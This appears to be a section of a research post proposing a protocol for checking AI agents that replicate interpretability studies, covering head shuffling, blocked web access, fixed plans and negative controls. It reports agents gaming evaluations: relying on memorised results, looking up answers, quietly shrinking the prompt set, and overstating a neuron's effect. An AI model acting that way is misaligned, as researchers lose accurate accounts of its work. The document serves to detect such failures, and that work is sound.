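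Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe *Mechanist*, a system in which a separate verification agent tests whether a conclusion holds when the method, data or model changes. Its case studies used Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers had *Mechanist* reproduce 16 existing papers and found that it ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code. Because the papers already existed, the model may have reproduced findings from its training data, which is also a concern with the IOI tests.

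Better tools may help agents less than expected. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly improved the work of interpretability agents.

### A protocol for agent replications

These results suggest that anyone who gives a replication to an agent should check what the underlying model already knows. A model that can name the IOI heads without tools, for example, is a poor choice for an IOI replication. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs, checks for prior knowledge by asking the model for the answer from the task description alone, then rerunning the agent on renamed or paraphrased tasks.

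An unpublished task is better, such as the surname task if nobody has written about it. If the task has to be a known one, the researcher can shuffle the heads within each layer, together with their weights. This gives the heads new numbers but leaves the model's output the same up to rounding error. If head 9.9 became 9.2 and the agent still called 9.9 a name mover, that would show it was relying on the published result. The shuffle doesn't hide the algorithm, so the agent could still make an informed guess about the heads' roles.

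The agent should also work without web access. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on the hardest tool by looking up known structures instead of reproducing the tool. The study searched transcripts for signs of prior knowledge and measured how much of each agent's code exactly matched the original. Both checks would apply to circuit replications, although the IOI transcripts show that prior knowledge can leave few traces.

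The agent should fix its plan and predictions in advance, as a human researcher would, and save them in a file that it can't later edit. If the IOI agent had first required its circuit to retain at least 80% of the model's performance, the circuit would clearly have failed at −4.2%. If the agent had also fixed the number of prompts, its switch to 20 examples would have been obvious.

For an unpublished task there is no list of roles to mark against, but the researcher can mark predictions about new interventions. On the surname task, the agent might predict whether patching a given head will raise the logit difference, lower it or leave it alone on prompts where "table" replaces "Stone". The researcher then repeats the test with scrambled tool outputs as a negative control. The numbers here are invented:

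| What the agent receives | Correct predictions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 14 |
| Real tool outputs | 25 |
| Scrambled tool outputs | 13 |

In this example, the experiments account for about 11 correct predictions. If the agent had scored 15 with real outputs, it would have learned almost nothing from them, however convincing its report was. The agent should also be allowed to answer that it found no role, and it should usually give that answer when the outputs are scrambled.

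Finally, a second agent or a person should rerun the work from the plan and the code, without seeing the report. Bai and colleagues used the same model in a new session, which catches missing steps and undeclared choices. A different model or a person would be safer, because a second copy of the same model may have memorized the same papers and may make the same mistakes. The rerun should use a read-only copy of the files and the full dataset.

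A person should still compare the report's claims with the recorded numbers. The reviewers in the audit found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of multilingual tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.
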